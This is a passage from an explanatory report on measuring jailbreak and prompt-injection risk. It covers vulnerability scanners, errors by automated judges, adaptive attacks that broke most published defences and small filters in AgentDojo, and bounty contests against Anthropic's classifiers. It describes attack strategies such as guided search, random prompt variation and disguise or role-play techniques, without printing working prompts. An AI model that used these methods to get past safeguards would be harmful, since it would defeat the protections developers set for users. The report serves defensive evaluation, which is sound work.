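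Judges' mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the researchers sent unchanged requests several times. The measured success rate was 100% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases and 50% with a stricter one. The paper does not determine how many of the extra successes are harmful answers that the model usually suppresses and how many are incoherent answers that happen to satisfy the judge.

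The success rate per attempt, p, can also change during the attack. An attacker can raise p by learning from each refusal. A developer can end the attempts early by closing the account, or lower p with a patch if somebody notices the attack in time. Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours to complete a round of patching once its staff have collected enough examples. In that time, a program that sends one request per second would make between 57,600 and 86,400 attempts.

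## How automated scanners find rare failures

A scanner is a program that writes attacks, sends them to a model and scores the answers, so nobody has to write and check thousands of requests by hand. Developers use scanners to find failures before attackers do, but some of the best-known scanners are free to download, so attackers can use them too. The failures a scanner finds depend mainly on how it chooses its attacks, and the reliability of its results depends on the judge, which is the part that scores the answers.

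### The parts of a scanner

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024) compares four scanners and finds the same basic design in each. The scanner sends attacks to the target, which is the model or service under test. These attacks can come from a fixed list, or a second language model can write them during the test. A judge then decides whether each attack succeeded, and the scanner lists the successes in a report. The judge can be a simple rule, such as a search for certain words, or another language model.

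One of the four is garak, from the chip company NVIDIA. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *garak* as a counterpart to Nmap, which sends data to a computer network to find out what is running there. Each of garak's attack components, called probes, looks for one kind of weakness. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the current version has more than 190 probes, which cover false claims and leaks of private data as well as jailbreaks. Optional components can translate, paraphrase or encode a prompt before garak sends it. By default, garak collects five answers to each prompt, and components called detectors check them for the relevant failure.

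The target can be a bare model or a complete application with its filters switched on. A scan of the bare model tests the refusal training but gives no information about the residual rate.

For each probe, the report gives the number of answers that passed and marks the result as a failure if even one did not. A separate log records the successful attacks. Users can group the results by different published lists of security risks, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that the same scan can produce different headline results depending on the grouping.

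PyRIT, from Microsoft, relies more on language models. In the version that Brokman and colleagues tested, one model writes the attacks and another judges the answers. PyRIT can also hold a conversation with the target, with the judge deciding after each answer whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. Users can rewrite the instructions for both models, or write an opening prompt and let the program vary it. Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT the easiest of the four to customize, but only for people who are good at writing such instructions. They recommended garak for teams that test many different products and want a large collection of ready-made attacks.

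### Three ways to choose the next attack

A fixed library can find only failures that somebody has already described. Developers can still run it after every update to see whether an old failure has come back. But a good result may only mean that the developer trained the filter on the same public attacks. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a test that follows a set plan can be brittle and covers a limited part of the possible prompts.

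Random variation, as in the Best-of-N attack by Hughes and colleagues, changes a known prompt without using the results of earlier attempts. It can find failures that no library contains if they are close to a prompt the scanner already has and are not too rare.

Guided search uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. One of garak's probes does this with a language model that garak's developers fine-tuned on conversations in which other models had failed. The probe sends prompts to the target and adapts them to its answers. Methods such as GCG use a model's gradients to work out which changes to a prompt would make an attack more likely to succeed. This requires a copy of the model, but Derczynski and colleagues note that attacks found on one model often work on others.

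Guided search can find a jailbreak in far fewer attempts than random search. Suppose a jailbreak requires five changes to a prompt, and a random variation has an independent one in ten chance of making each of them. About one variation in 100,000 will make all five. If the scanner can detect when it has made one of the changes, it can keep that change and look for the next. It then needs about ten attempts for each change, or about 50 in total.

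Guided search works only if the scanner can detect partial progress. If a near miss and a hopeless attempt both produce the same refusal, guided search is no faster than random variation. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 helps the search much more than a filter that only blocks or allows. Guided search also tends to keep improving whichever attack first looks promising, so it can miss an unrelated failure that gives no early sign. A fixed library of attacks might include one that triggers that failure, so it is useful to run more than one method.

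### How an error can be nearby and still hard to hit

Image classifiers, which identify the object in a picture, illustrate the difference between sampling and searching. They make mistakes when somebody adds random noise to a picture, and also when somebody deliberately makes tiny changes that a person would barely notice. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that the mistakes caused by tiny changes are no more surprising than the errors in noise, because the error rate in noise roughly predicts how small a deliberate change can be and still cause a mistake.

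A picture with n numbers in it is a point in n-dimensional space. Noise of size σ adds a random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the pictures that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The only part of the noise that matters is the part that points straight at the boundary, and this part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no matter how many dimensions there are. A bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. So if 1% of noisy pictures cause an error, the boundary must be 2.33σ away from the original picture. For an error rate μ below one half, the formula is

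distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Random noise moves the picture in every direction at once, so its typical length is σ√n, which is 100σ for a picture with 10,000 numbers. That is about 43 times the shortest step to an error, which is 2.33σ for an attacker who knows the right direction. The noise still misses 99% of the time because nearly all of its length is in directions that don't matter.

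By the same formula, lowering the error rate does little to hinder an attacker who searches for errors. If a developer cuts the rate from 1% to one in a million, an attacker who relies on random noise needs 10,000 times as many attempts, but the distance to the nearest error only about doubles, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several of them. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used a guided search to look for the closest error. For most pictures, the search found an error near the predicted distance. The biggest exception was a classifier trained to resist deliberate changes, whose errors were further away than predicted. In one example, 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture were labelled as a miniature poodle. The noise had a length of 31.4, the formula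 predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. It guarantees that at least half of the noisy pictures are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, but the original picture could in principle be much further from one.

This is only an analogy for jailbreaks. A prompt is made of words, so an attacker cannot take an arbitrarily small step in a chosen direction. Changing the words can also change what the prompt asks for, whereas Ford and colleagues assume that a picture of a panda still shows a panda after noise is added. Outsiders also usually cannot see a commercial model's internal numbers, which would help them find the direction.

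In some experiments, Biroli added noise to a model's numerical representation of harmful prompts, then trained a linear formula to predict from the model's activations which noisy versions would succeed most often. On new data, the formula explained 69% of the variation in how often they succeeded. This suggests that a few directions may matter far more than the rest in language models too, though Biroli did not measure the distance to the nearest jailbreak.

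### What more computing power buys

Developers can also run the same scanner for longer or on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much this helps in software testing, using two popular fuzzers, nearly 300 programs and more than four years of computing time. They simulated larger numbers of machines by speeding up the recorded runs and ignored the overhead of coordinating the machines, so their results are optimistic.

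With 512 machines instead of one, the time to find a set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute. Finding additional vulnerabilities in the same amount of time was much harder, because each new one required multiplying the number of machines. If one more vulnerability takes twice as many machines, ten more take about a thousand times as many.

Böhme and Falk explain this by differences in how rare bugs are. Suppose one bug appears in one test out of 1,000, another in one out of 2,000, another in one out of 4,000, and so on. Doubling the number of tests would then typically find only one more bug. The rule would not hold if all the remaining bugs were equally rare, since a modest increase in computing power could then find most of them. It was also only approximate in practice. For several programs the returns were even worse, while for one, progress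 suddenly sped up after a long run.

Jailbreak tactics seem to vary in rarity in a similar way, since *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a few common tactics and very many rare ones. A developer who runs the same scanner for twice as long should therefore expect to find a few more kinds of jailbreak, not twice as many. Guided search may not avoid these diminishing returns, since both fuzzers in the study already used feedback. They kept any input that reached a new part of the program and built new inputs from it.

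In software, the rule somewhat helps defenders, because a company that scans heavily before a release can leave attackers needing far more machines to find new bugs. Böhme and Falk imagine a company that runs its fuzzer on a hundred times its usual number of machines, finds five serious bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need about a hundred times as many machines as the company used to find five more.

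This argument applies less well to jailbreaks. Fixing a software bug normally removes it, whereas a patched filter often still lets some variants through. The attacker may also have a better tool than the developer. When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers about their results, one replied that better methods of generating inputs and using feedback can cut the cost by orders of magnitude. An attacker's scanner may therefore often find a failure that the developer's scanner almost never finds. The exponential cost is a good reason for developers to invest in better attacks instead of more machines, but it gives them little assurance about attackers who have done the same.

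### What a clean scan proves

A scan that finds nothing still provides some information. The formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent attempts all fail, to 5% gives the highest success rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 attempts without a success, a developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.1%. But if the rate were 0.1%, an attacker who made another 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million attempts without a success.

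The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. With garak's default settings, 3,000 answers come from only 600 prompts. If the five answers to each prompt always succeeded or failed together, the scan would contain only 600 independent results, and the limit would be 0.5%. The limit is also an average over all the attacks in the scan. If the developer spread 3,000 answers evenly over 190 probes, each probe would get about 16, and the limit for any one probe would be around 17%. An attack that works 10% of the time would therefore have a fair chance of going undetected.

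As with any static test, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the scan, and a technique missing from the library could work every time. The limit also does not cover guided search. In the image example, an error rate of 0.1% on noisy images would put the nearest error only 3.1σ away, and 3,000 samples without an error could not rule out that rate.

Feng and colleagues suggest extending their formula to include a share π of requests that never succeed, so that the overall success rate levels off at 1 − π. A scan with no successes cannot establish which requests belong to that share, because a request that has failed 3,000 times may just have a very low chance of success.

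A developer who can see the model's internal probabilities can learn more from a scan that finds no failures by using the extreme-value method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The method's forecasts improved disproportionately as the researchers tested more prompts.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far these calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for what happens when it isn't. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, and f is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake, then

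measured success rate = t·a + f·(1 − a).

The table uses an invented judge that flags 90% of successful attacks and 2% of failed ones, which would be quite good:

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of flagged answers that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 98% |
| 4% | 5.5% | 65% |
| 0.4% | 2.4% | 15% |
| 0% | 2% | 0% |

The judge's mistakes hardly matter when attacks succeed 50% of the time, but they can account for much of the measured success rate once filters have cut it to a few percent. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. If a developer improved the filter so that the true success rate fell tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%, the measured rate would fall by only a little more than half. Even with a perfect filter, the measured rate would be 2%.

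Biroli's data show that real judges can be much worse. When two automatic judges scored the same answers, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and a classifier from the HarmBench project flagged 0.3%. Biroli then had a human reviewer check 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier.

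The human check also found that 3% of the answers that both judges had passed were harmful, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 9%. Since both judges passed about 95% of all answers, the missed ones could make up nearly 3% of the total, several times as many as the judges correctly flagged. The true rate may therefore have been around 3.5%, although the correctly flagged answers alone would suggest a rate well below 1%. Granite Guardian's 4.4% would then be roughly right, but only because its false alarms happened to offset the harmful answers it missed. These figures depend on a small sample and on one view of what counts as harm.

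Brokman and colleagues looked for such errors in scanners. They ran garak, PyRIT and two others, Giskard and CyberSecEval, against four language models with about 5,000 prompts, and labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand. In the worst case, one of garak's detectors had an error rate of 37% in identifying successful attacks. For jailbreaks against GPT-4o, the four scanners reported the following:

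| Scanner | Measured success rate | Margin of error from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| garak | 55% | 16.8 points |
| CyberSecEval | 49% | 14.3 points |
| PyRIT | 9% | 8.9 points |
| Giskard | 8% | 3.1 points |

Much of the gap between 8% and 55% must come from the attacks, since each scanner used its own. But PyRIT's margin of error was about as large as its success rate, even though its judges were among the more reliable ones. The test used 2024 versions, and all these tools have probably changed since, so the results are more useful as a warning about the method than as a guide to which scanner to use now.

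Some errors were simple. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it classed as a refusal an answer in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule missed a successful attack because the answer lacked a colon. Language models used as judges made subtler mistakes. In one case, the target was told to give two answers, one refusing and one complying. The judge labeled the second answer harmful but counted the whole reply as a refusal. Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set a minimum accuracy for judges, and that a scanner should not qualify to test for any weakness on which its judge falls below that minimum.

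### How repetition and search make judge errors worse

A judge that is accurate enough for single attempts may fail badly when a scanner makes many attempts per request. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent, then 50 attempts per request will produce at least one false success on 39.5% of requests. A scan could then report an ASR@50 of about 40% even if no answer was harmful.

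Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 and collected 100 answers to each. The success rate was 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and 80% with a trained classifier. When they read the answers themselves, they informally estimated the rate at about 42%. Judge error therefore explains more than half of the apparent 100%, but 42% is still high for a model that refused all 50 requests when asked once.

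A language model used as a judge may call the same answer harmful one time and harmless the next, because its output is partly random. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, tested four attacks on five models with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, the rewriting attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

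The drop disappeared when the judge's randomness was switched off, so the judge must have caused it. More randomness could make the drop much larger. For Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the request over several messages, the success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with a fixed judge and 32% with a highly random one. These numbers are rough because some tests used only ten requests, so one changed verdict moves the result by ten points. The paper also contradicts itself, describing the judge's randomness as raising success rates in the introduction and lowering them in the results. The attacks' ranking by success rate stayed the same throughout.

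Monteuuis and colleagues treat the ten-verdict rate, which counts an attack as successful only if the judge says so all ten times, as the more trustworthy one. That is reasonable if the judge's mistakes are random, but a judge that always misreads a certain kind of answer will be wrong all ten times. The stricter rule also excludes real successes that the judge misses even once. Switching off the judge's randomness makes its verdicts consistent and helps researchers repeat each other's work, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

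Guided search uses the judge's scores to decide what to try next, so if the judge tends to give high scores to confident nonsense, the search will learn to produce it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using one judge to guide the attack and a different one to measure the final result.

The most reliable way to remove false alarms is to have people read every flagged answer, as Hughes and colleagues did. This is practical when successes are rare. With the hypothetical judge from the table, 3,000 failed attacks would produce about 60 false alarms, which one person could check in a day. Missed successes are much harder to handle. If a judge misses 37% of successful attacks, a scan of 3,000 attempts that flags nothing limits the true success rate to about 0.16% instead of 0.1%, which is tolerable. But people first have to measure the judge's miss rate by reading many of the answers it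 didn't flag.

### People and scanners compared

Even with a perfect judge, a scanner may be worse than people at devising attacks. This was clearly true of the automated attacks in common use in 2024. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues), a study led by the data company Scale AI, compared experienced red teamers with six automated attacks on 240 harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request, each spending at most 30 minutes. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes.

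The defences were different ways of training Llama 3 8B to resist jailbreaks, with no separate filter. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded against three of them:

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | All six automated attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, also known as circuit breakers | 52% | 5% | 8% |
| LAT | 75% | 6% | 10% |
| DERTA | 88% | 35% | 68% |

People also succeeded on 70% of the requests to Cygnet, Gray Swan's protected model. Automated attacks had a 0% success rate against it in its developers' tests, although Li and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly. The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger, since they favoured Cygnet over RR, which people found harder to break. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

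The comparison was uneven, however, because the people could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they left out Crescendo, the automated attack most similar to what their red teamers did, because its code was not yet available. The result therefore combines the advantage of people over programs with the advantage of conversations over single messages, and the study cannot separate the two.

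Automated attacks soon caught up with human red teamers on two of these defences, circuit breakers and Cygnet. The random variations of Hughes and colleagues did about as well as the humans had, using single messages but up to 10,000 attempts per request, and on a somewhat different set of requests. Against these defences, many random attempts could apparently make up for a lack of skill.

The scanners PyRIT and garak now include attacks that continue over several messages and adapt to the target's answers, and Crescendo has become one of the standard attacks that researchers test. These tools cover much of what the six attacks in 2024 left out. But the recent results come from different models, requests and judges, so they do not show whether the best programs now find more jailbreaks than the best people do. Attackers can also combine automated and manual methods, as experts did when they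 found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

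## How filters hold up when attackers adapt

Unlike a fixed set of attacks, a real attacker can find out what a filter blocks and change the attack in response. Researchers call someone who does this an adaptive attacker. Against adaptive attackers, some filters stop almost nothing, while one has had a single serious failure in nearly 200,000 attempts. The gap comes partly from differences between the filters and partly from differences in what the researchers counted.

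### Why a static test understates the risk

A developer has to finish a filter before anyone can attack it, so the attacker always chooses last. A static test averages the results of a fixed collection of m attacks. If s(aⱼ) is the chance that attack aⱼ succeeds, then

static rate = (1/m) · Σⱼ s(aⱼ).

An adaptive attacker has no use for the average. What matters is the most effective attack in A, the much larger set of everything the attacker could try:

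adaptive rate = max s(a), over all a in A.

The largest value in a set can't be smaller than the average, so if A includes the test collection, the adaptive rate is at least as high as the static one.

An adaptive attacker can succeed far more often than a static test would indicate. Suppose a filter always stops 96 of 100 known techniques and never stops the other four. A static test that tries each technique once would measure a 4% attack success rate. An attacker who tries the techniques in random order needs about 20 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then use it for every later request, so getting answers to 50 forbidden questions would take about 70 attempts. If each of the 100 techniques worked 4% of the time instead, the static test would give the same 4% on average, but the attacker would learn nothing from a success and would need about 1,250 attempts to get the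 50 answers.

Nobody can try everything in A, so an adaptive test measures only the best attack found with the time and money available. A high success rate proves that the filter is weak, but attackers who give up too early may get a low rate even against a weak filter.

In computer security, the usual assumption has long been that the attacker knows how the defence works. In research on image classifiers, attackers regularly broke newly published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language model researchers have largely forgotten these lessons. Most test their defences on old collections of attacks, or run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

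### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published their results in October 2025 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked each of 12 published defences with whichever of four methods seemed most likely to work: calculations that use the model's internal numbers, an attacking model trained on the results of its own attempts, a search program in which a language model keeps revising the most promising attempts, and human attackers.

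Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, mostly in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a calendar. The table covers the eight that are not filters:

| Defence | Type | What it does | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Marks the text the model should trust | 99% |
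| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Adds an instruction tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Disrupts the model's processing of harmful content | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Teaches the model to ignore instructions hidden in data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Does the same for agents | 96% |
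| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Checks whether a text distracts a second model from a hidden task | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. The rate for MetaSecAlign, for example, was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some they had adapted to it themselves. The figure of over 80% for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which it performed instead of the user's. Its accuracy on that task was about the same with no defence.

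The success rate of attacks on Circuit Breakers can depend heavily on the attacker. The best automated attack that Li and colleagues tried in 2024 succeeded on 5% of requests. People and mass random changes each reached 52%, and the attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained reached 100%. The tests used different models and requests, but most of the increase probably came from better attacks.

The high rates in the table also depend on the model. The figures for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the same search program succeeded in 47% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75% when there was no defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this.

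They also deliberately left out one family of defences, in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add new ones. Against these designs, the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. They only suit tasks whose steps don't depend on what the agent reads, and they don't help against jailbreaks, where the user gives the harmful instruction directly. Still, they are a reason not to generalise "12 out of 12" to all possible defences.

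### The four filters

The remaining four defences are filters that check text for hidden instructions before an agent acts on it. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial product from Google, which has not published its design.

Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something else, such as sending data to a stranger. The search program could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and after each one it received the filter's verdict and its confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were as follows:

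| Filter | Success of a static attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard is the clearest case of a misleading static test, since the success rate of attacks against it rose from 0% to 71% once the attack could adapt. It was still the most resistant of the four filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. A version tuned to interfere less might have stopped fewer attacks. PromptGuard and Model Armor let through nearly as many static attacks as no filter, so they offered little protection even before the attacks adapted.

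The filters made the attacker work harder, but not by much. The median number of attempts before the first success rose from 13 to between 21 and 46. These medians exclude the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the extra effort.

The gap between the two kinds of test was even larger for GPT-5 Mini. The static attack never succeeded against it, even with no filter, so a developer who had run only that test might have concluded that no filter was needed. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter, and in 49% to 81% with one of the four filters, depending on the filter.

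Many of the successful attacks contained nothing that looked harmful out of context. Instructions to delete a file or invite a colleague are normal in office work, so a filter that blocked them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Harmful and harmless requests overlap here too, and adaptive attackers search for text in that overlap. Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more filters of this kind does not solve the problem, although they think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

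Their results are weaker evidence about filters like Anthropic's. The three filters with published designs are far smaller than the language models Anthropic fine-tunes as filters, and they check incoming text but not the AI agent's later actions. An exchange classifier has more information because it checks each answer together with the request. Its task may also be easier, because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are rarer in ordinary traffic than instructions to delete a file.

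### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run, so the group had more chances to find the right idea. In a fairer comparison, with the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the program did about as well as a strong individual. The best of the three succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it did.

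The share of submissions that succeeded was much lower, and it wasn't always lower with a filter than without one. In one task with the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no filter and 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard almost certainly didn't help the attackers. More likely, the rate rose because shorter attacks scored more points, so anyone who had found a successful attack would keep sending trimmed versions of it. When people can learn from their successes, the success rate per attempt depends on when they stop submitting.

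With GPT-5 Mini in the same task, only about 1% of submissions got past PromptGuard. Somebody had still found a way through, but a developer who saw only that figure might think the filter was working.

### Other tests with agents

Another group had found similar results a few months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for agents. They adapted their attacks to each defence and bypassed all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%.

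*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a less dramatic result for newer models. Three leading language models attacked three others in 21 scenarios involving prompt injection and manipulation. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could change its approach after seeing each answer. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds.

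The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% in the first round and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds. Repetition alone could explain a good part of this rise. With a 1% chance of success per round, 15 independent rounds would succeed about 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the answers. The highest rate, 19.0%, is above that, which suggests that adapting helped, but by much less than the difference between 1% and 19%.

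Jain and colleagues also found that combining the results of all three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best model found alone. A developer who tests a defence with only one automated attacker, even an adaptive one, could therefore miss more than half of what a varied group would find. The attacks also had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, so a filter trained on published examples would have seen few like them.

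Average success rates hid specific weaknesses, which an attacker who can choose the target and the task will exploit. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The numbers of runs were small, but the uncertainty ranges for that scenario, 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4, do not overlap.

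These tests measured the models' own defenses, with no mention of a separate filter. They are relevant here because they show how much adapting helps an attacker when the first attempt almost always fails, as it does against a good filter.

### Public attacks on Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have held up much better, although not perfectly. The company first invited 405 people to attack the early prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent at least 3,000 hours trying to find one, and probably closer to 4,700.

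Nobody succeeded, and no participant got answers to more than six of the ten questions when the researchers required about as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it exploited a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output filter had flagged it. Attackers can exploit faults in the surrounding software as well as in the classifier, and testing the classifier alone would not have found this one.

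In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and the company paid them $55,000 in total.

Only one of the four had what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to change the technique substantially for some questions and feed the model parts of the previous answer. The other two used techniques that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The successful methods included disguising the text, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, all familiar kinds of attack by then. The filters' training data included many kinds of disguise, but the attackers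 found versions that still worked.

Far more people got past at least one question. The company's chart shows 339 users passing the first question and gives the same number for all participants, so the participant count probably leaves out people who never got that far. The week would look like a failure to a developer who worries about any forbidden answer, but more reassuring to one who worries about somebody getting help with a whole weapons project.

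The same distinction matters for the later versions of the filters. Cunningham and colleagues counted how many of the high-risk vulnerabilities, which answered more than five of the eight questions, answered all eight:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
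| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade excludes those that experts found outside the paid programme, so the same count for the final version does not prove that none exist. If attackers had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as against the original design, the expected number in 198,000 attempts would have been about one, with roughly a one in three chance of finding none. The questions and prize rules also changed between some of the tests.

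Even so, about 1.7 million attempts on four versions of these filters uncovered only 21 high-risk vulnerabilities. The attackers were paid to adapt and could see which attempts failed. By contrast, the search usually got past the four small filters in AgentDojo within a few dozen attempts.

### Rates for one attempt and for many

Developers now publish some of their own results by number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate figures for different settings. According to VentureBeat, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

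If every scenario had been equally hard and each attempt independent, a success rate of 17.8% would have risen to 86% after ten attempts. The actual rate was still below that after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. The safeguards clearly helped, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts. The difference between the two settings was far larger than the difference the safeguards made, which suggests that a developer may gain more by restricting what an agent can do than by filtering what it reads.

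Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarised Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. It gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts, which would make the model very hard to attack. It could also be the success rate of a single attempt. In that case, if all scenarios are equally hard, an attacker would break a scenario within 200 attempts 56% of the time.

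Anthropic describes Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents, so the fivefold improvement in coding may not hold elsewhere. Mythos 5 got the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, though.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on training the model to refuse. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But a single refusal rate can't show how much the remaining 8.5% would grow if attackers kept trying. OpenAI also retested the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and says it ran its newest automated attackers against it.

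### Why the results differ so much

Defenses have held up differently against adaptive attacks. With the small filters in AgentDojo, attacks mostly succeeded nearly as often as with no filter. Against newer models relying on their own defenses, the attack success rate started near zero and rose slowly as attackers made more attempts. Against Anthropic's filters for weapons questions, attackers found one serious failure per roughly 80,000 attempts on average.

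Some of the difference comes only from how successes were counted. Nasr and colleagues treated their human participants as one attacker, who succeeded in a scenario if anybody did. By that standard, the participants in Anthropic's public test also scored 100%, because at least four people got past each of the eight questions. The two results differ in how long the attacks took. The search program needed a median of 46 attempts to get past PIGuard, whereas the public needed most of a week, and a large part of 300,000 chats, before anybody got through all eight questions.

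The attackers' goals were also different. In AgentDojo, the attacker needed only one wrong action from the agent. In Anthropic's test, the attacker needed detailed answers to eight questions, and a universal jailbreak had to get them all with one technique. A filter can therefore leak single answers regularly and still make universal jailbreaks rare. For example, if a technique had an independent 50% chance of working on each question, it would work on all eight only 0.4% of the time. Real questions are not independent, because a disguise that gets one past the filter will often work for the next, so the true figure would be higher.

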